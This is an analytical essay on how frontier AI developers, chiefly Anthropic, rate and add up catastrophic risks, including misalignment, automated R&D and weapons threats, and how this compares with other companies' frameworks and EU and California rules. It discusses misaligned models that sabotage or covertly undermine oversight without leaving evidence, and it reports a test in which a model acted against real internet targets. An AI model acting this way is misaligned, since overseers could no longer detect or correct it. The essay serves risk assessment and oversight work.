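METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the 2025 pilot. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the February rating of "very low" for automated R&D. The reviewers, who also saw some material Anthropic hasn't published, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

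The review has two versions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as METR received it, rather than the updated one, which anticipates changes to Anthropic's public text.

METR's finding is about the argument, so it doesn't show that the risk is higher than "very low". In the terms of Ord and colleagues, it raises the probability that the argument is unsound, but the risk in that case must still be estimated separately.

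Anthropic's evidence on this threat had become weak by February. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. To judge whether the model had that ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom said the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

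That result is weaker than "0 of 16" sounds, because the question had a cut-off at 50%, so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and still answered no. In Anthropic's favour, replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating the work of a top research team, and a catastrophe would need more still. Someone who gave the first step a 40% chance and all the remaining steps together 0.1% would get a total of 0.04%. But that total is low almost entirely because of the 0.1%, which the survey didn't cover.

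### A formula for misalignment risk

Anthropic's second report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August 2026, is much more formal. It renames the sabotage threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from misaligned computations in its models. It then splits that risk into three parts:

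R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises on its own and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from the same kind of misalignment but does harm by some other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model deliberately puts into a model.

Anthropic divides the covered part again, into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, it multiplies the probability *P* that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm *H* if it does, and the fraction *U* of that harm that mitigations fail to prevent.

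In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but it isn't obvious how to measure their terms. Although this criticism is fair, the definitions solve two problems from the earlier sections. Every misaligned computation belongs to exactly one part, so nothing is counted twice. The parts are expected harms, so they add up correctly even if they share causes.

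Invented numbers show how the formula behaves:

| Kind of misalignment | *P* | *H* | *U* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | $100 billion | 50% | $50 million |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% | $1 billion | 20% | $10 million |

Here the least likely kind contributes more than 80% of the total because its harm is so large. Anthropic argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that mitigations are somewhat likely to limit it. It does not separately rate how much harm such misalignment would do, so one factor in what may be the largest term is missing.

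The formula is correct only if its third factor, *U*, is the fraction of the total harm that gets past the mitigations. Suppose a kind of misalignment has two equally likely forms. One does $1 million of harm, of which 10% gets past the mitigations, and the other does $100 million, of which 90% does. The average harm is $50.5 million, and about $45 million of it gets past, so *U* is 89%. It is this high because the more harmful form is also harder to stop. An assessor who thinks about a typical incident will tend to choose a number nearer 50%, the average of the two fractions, which would give an estimate of only about $25 million.

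### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic supports its ratings with eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims rest on the reasoning that a kind of misalignment is probably absent because Anthropic has seen no sign of it. These claims depend on Claim 1, because a lack of evidence proves little if a model can avoid leaving any. thezvi reports that Anthropic expects many of the other claims to fail if Claim 1 is false.

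This is a clear published example of a common cause, and stating the dependence is better practice than leaving readers to find it. The next step would be a conditional rating, which gives the risk separately for when Claim 1 is true and when it is false. Suppose the claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, and more than 90% of that comes from the case where the claim is false.

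Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk from pathways it doesn't cover is low. thezvi rejects this by analogy with machine learning, where researchers test a model on examples they didn't use to build it. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weaker evidence that the defences would stop an unforeseen pathway than success against eight pathways the designers had never considered. The objection doesn't show that the uncovered risk is high, and defences such as restricted access might stop pathways nobody thought of. Anthropic could test the claim by asking outsiders to write new pathways and counting how many its existing mitigations address.

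Under Claim 8, the risk from engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would have both the ability and a motive to cause it. thezvi points out that this alone keeps the overall rating from being lower than "low". This is right if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, since the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

### Why the ratings rose

The rating for sabotage risk, now called misalignment risk, rose from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks its claims support "very low" for the covered risk but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the change mainly to a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, acted against real targets on the internet.

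A rating of expected harm already accounts for uncertainty. A 5% chance that the argument is wrong raises the expected harm by a definite amount, and the rating should rise only if that amount is large enough. Anthropic may instead have moved from a best estimate to a cautious upper estimate. In that case, the August rating is a different kind of figure from February's, and readers can't combine it with the others as if they were all best estimates. Anthropic's stated reason is consistent with either explanation.

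The February rating was for "the risk of catastrophic outcomes", which sounds like a probability, while the August definition refers to expected harm. The two ratings might therefore differ partly because they measure different things.

Anthropic had already reported a rise in alignment risk in April, when its update for Claude Mythos Preview called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The system card for Mythos 5, the document released with the model, at first rated the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. A simple coherence check, comparing these two parts of the card, caught the inconsistency. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. The August rating, less than two months later, was "low".

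The other ratings changed as follows, with the August ratings from ai.rud.is:

| Threat model | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low, with less conviction |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher, but not above low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

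The blog describes automated R&D as staying at "low", but the February rating was "very low", so three of the four ratings rose. The mistake is easy to make because the February report uses both terms for this risk.

The rating for known weapons rose for a separate reason. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it made the February rating. It later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

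Within six months, one of the four February ratings turned out to rest partly on a false belief about safeguards, and METR found the argument for another inadequate. Four ratings are a tiny sample, and neither problem led to a known catastrophe. Still, the two problems are some evidence that the chance of a serious flaw in such an argument is well above the 1% that Ord and colleagues used as an example.

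The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't requested one for the August report. The next report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's schedule.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have mostly built their frameworks around capability thresholds set separately for each domain. The main examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The table describes their 2025 versions.

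| Framework | Domains | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability in a domain |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A critical capability level in a domain |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | How far the model would enable a listed threat scenario |

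None of the three frameworks has a rule for adding up risk across domains. A model just below every threshold gets the same result as one far below all of them, although the first probably carries more total risk. Separate thresholds can also miss risks from combinations of abilities. For example, a model slightly too weak at hacking to cross one threshold and slightly too weak at AI research to cross another might improve its own hacking skills after release.

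The first version of OpenAI's framework set a model's overall risk rating at the highest of its four category ratings. In 2024, OpenAI published an overall rating of medium for GPT-4o, which it had rated medium in persuasion and low in the other three categories. The highest rating is a valid lower bound on the total risk, but a model rated medium in all four categories would also have been medium overall, so the rule ignored any risk added by the other three.

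Meta's framework starts from threat scenarios, so it is the closest to the lists in the earlier sections. It reserves its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" at least one of the scenarios. "At least one" here refers to what the model can do, not to the total probability of harm. Because of the word "uniquely", the test counts only what a model adds to what is already available, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each claim that theirs adds nothing.

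Domain thresholds have a practical advantage because, as Koessler and colleagues describe, capabilities are easier to test than risks. A company can also attach a specific safeguard to each result. But nothing ensures that the risks left just below the thresholds add up to an acceptable total.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. In Commitment 3, signatories promise to analyse "each identified systemic risk". The Code uses "systemic risk" to mean a severe, large-scale risk from the most capable models. Signatories must estimate both the probability and severity of each risk, in either numbers or words.

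Commitment 4 of the Code concerns whether the risks are acceptable. The measure under it requires a company to decide this for each identified risk and for "the overall systemic risk". The AI Act also requires both judgments for high-risk systems. The Code sets no method for combining the risks and no limit for the total, so a company could comply with an overall judgment in words.

The Code applies this test to the risks from a single model, so a developer could still split its total risk among several models. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better on this point because they cover all the company's models at once.

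California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to give a figure or a judgment for all catastrophic risks combined.

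The definition also counts only harm from a "single incident". Thirty unrelated cyberattacks that each did $500 million of damage would cost $15 billion in total, but none would meet the definition. This cut-off suits a law about catastrophes, but it means that a developer can't use its SB 53 assessment as an estimate of its total expected harm.

### Independent ratings of the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practice already present among the twelve. Nearly all the frameworks lacked, among other things, a quantitative risk tolerance (a stated amount of risk the company will accept) and a systematic search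 for unknown risks.

Without a risk tolerance, there is nothing to compare a total with, and there is little basis for a leak term if no one has searched for unknown risks.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on a broader set of questions. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for existential safety planning.

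These ratings depend on what the raters chose to measure. Some of the people who scored the twelve frameworks work at SaferAI, which advocates quantitative risk modelling, so it isn't surprising that they marked companies down for lacking it. A score of 35% measures how closely a document follows good practice, and what the company actually does may be better or worse than what it wrote.

### Should developers publish numbers?

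Anthropic gives several reasons for its reluctance. It writes that the probabilities for automated R&D are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". For weapons, it finds test scores hard to translate into real-world risk because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, and experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters. In its policy, Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

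The critic thezvi accepts that one could in principle sum the expected harm from every misaligned computation, but doesn't know how to calculate the total or what to do with it.

Advocates of numbers, such as Koessler and colleagues, answer that uncertain estimates can inform a decision without settling it. A verbal rating such as "very low" is just as uncertain as the number behind it, and it hides how wide the uncertainty is. A company can also publish disagreement among its staff. If half of them put a risk at 0.01% and half at 1%, the mean is about 0.5%, and readers learn more from the hundredfold gap than from "very low". Anthropic already makes rough estimates of expected damages for some threats when it sets priorities, so some of the numbers exist.

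The critics seem right about publishing ranges, since even a very wide range would let outsiders look for contradictions between threat models. They are less clearly right about precise limits, because a company can't tell whether it is under a 1% limit when its total is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

A developer that isn't ready to publish estimates could at least publish the range of probabilities covered by each term it uses for likelihood, as the FAA does for "extremely remote".
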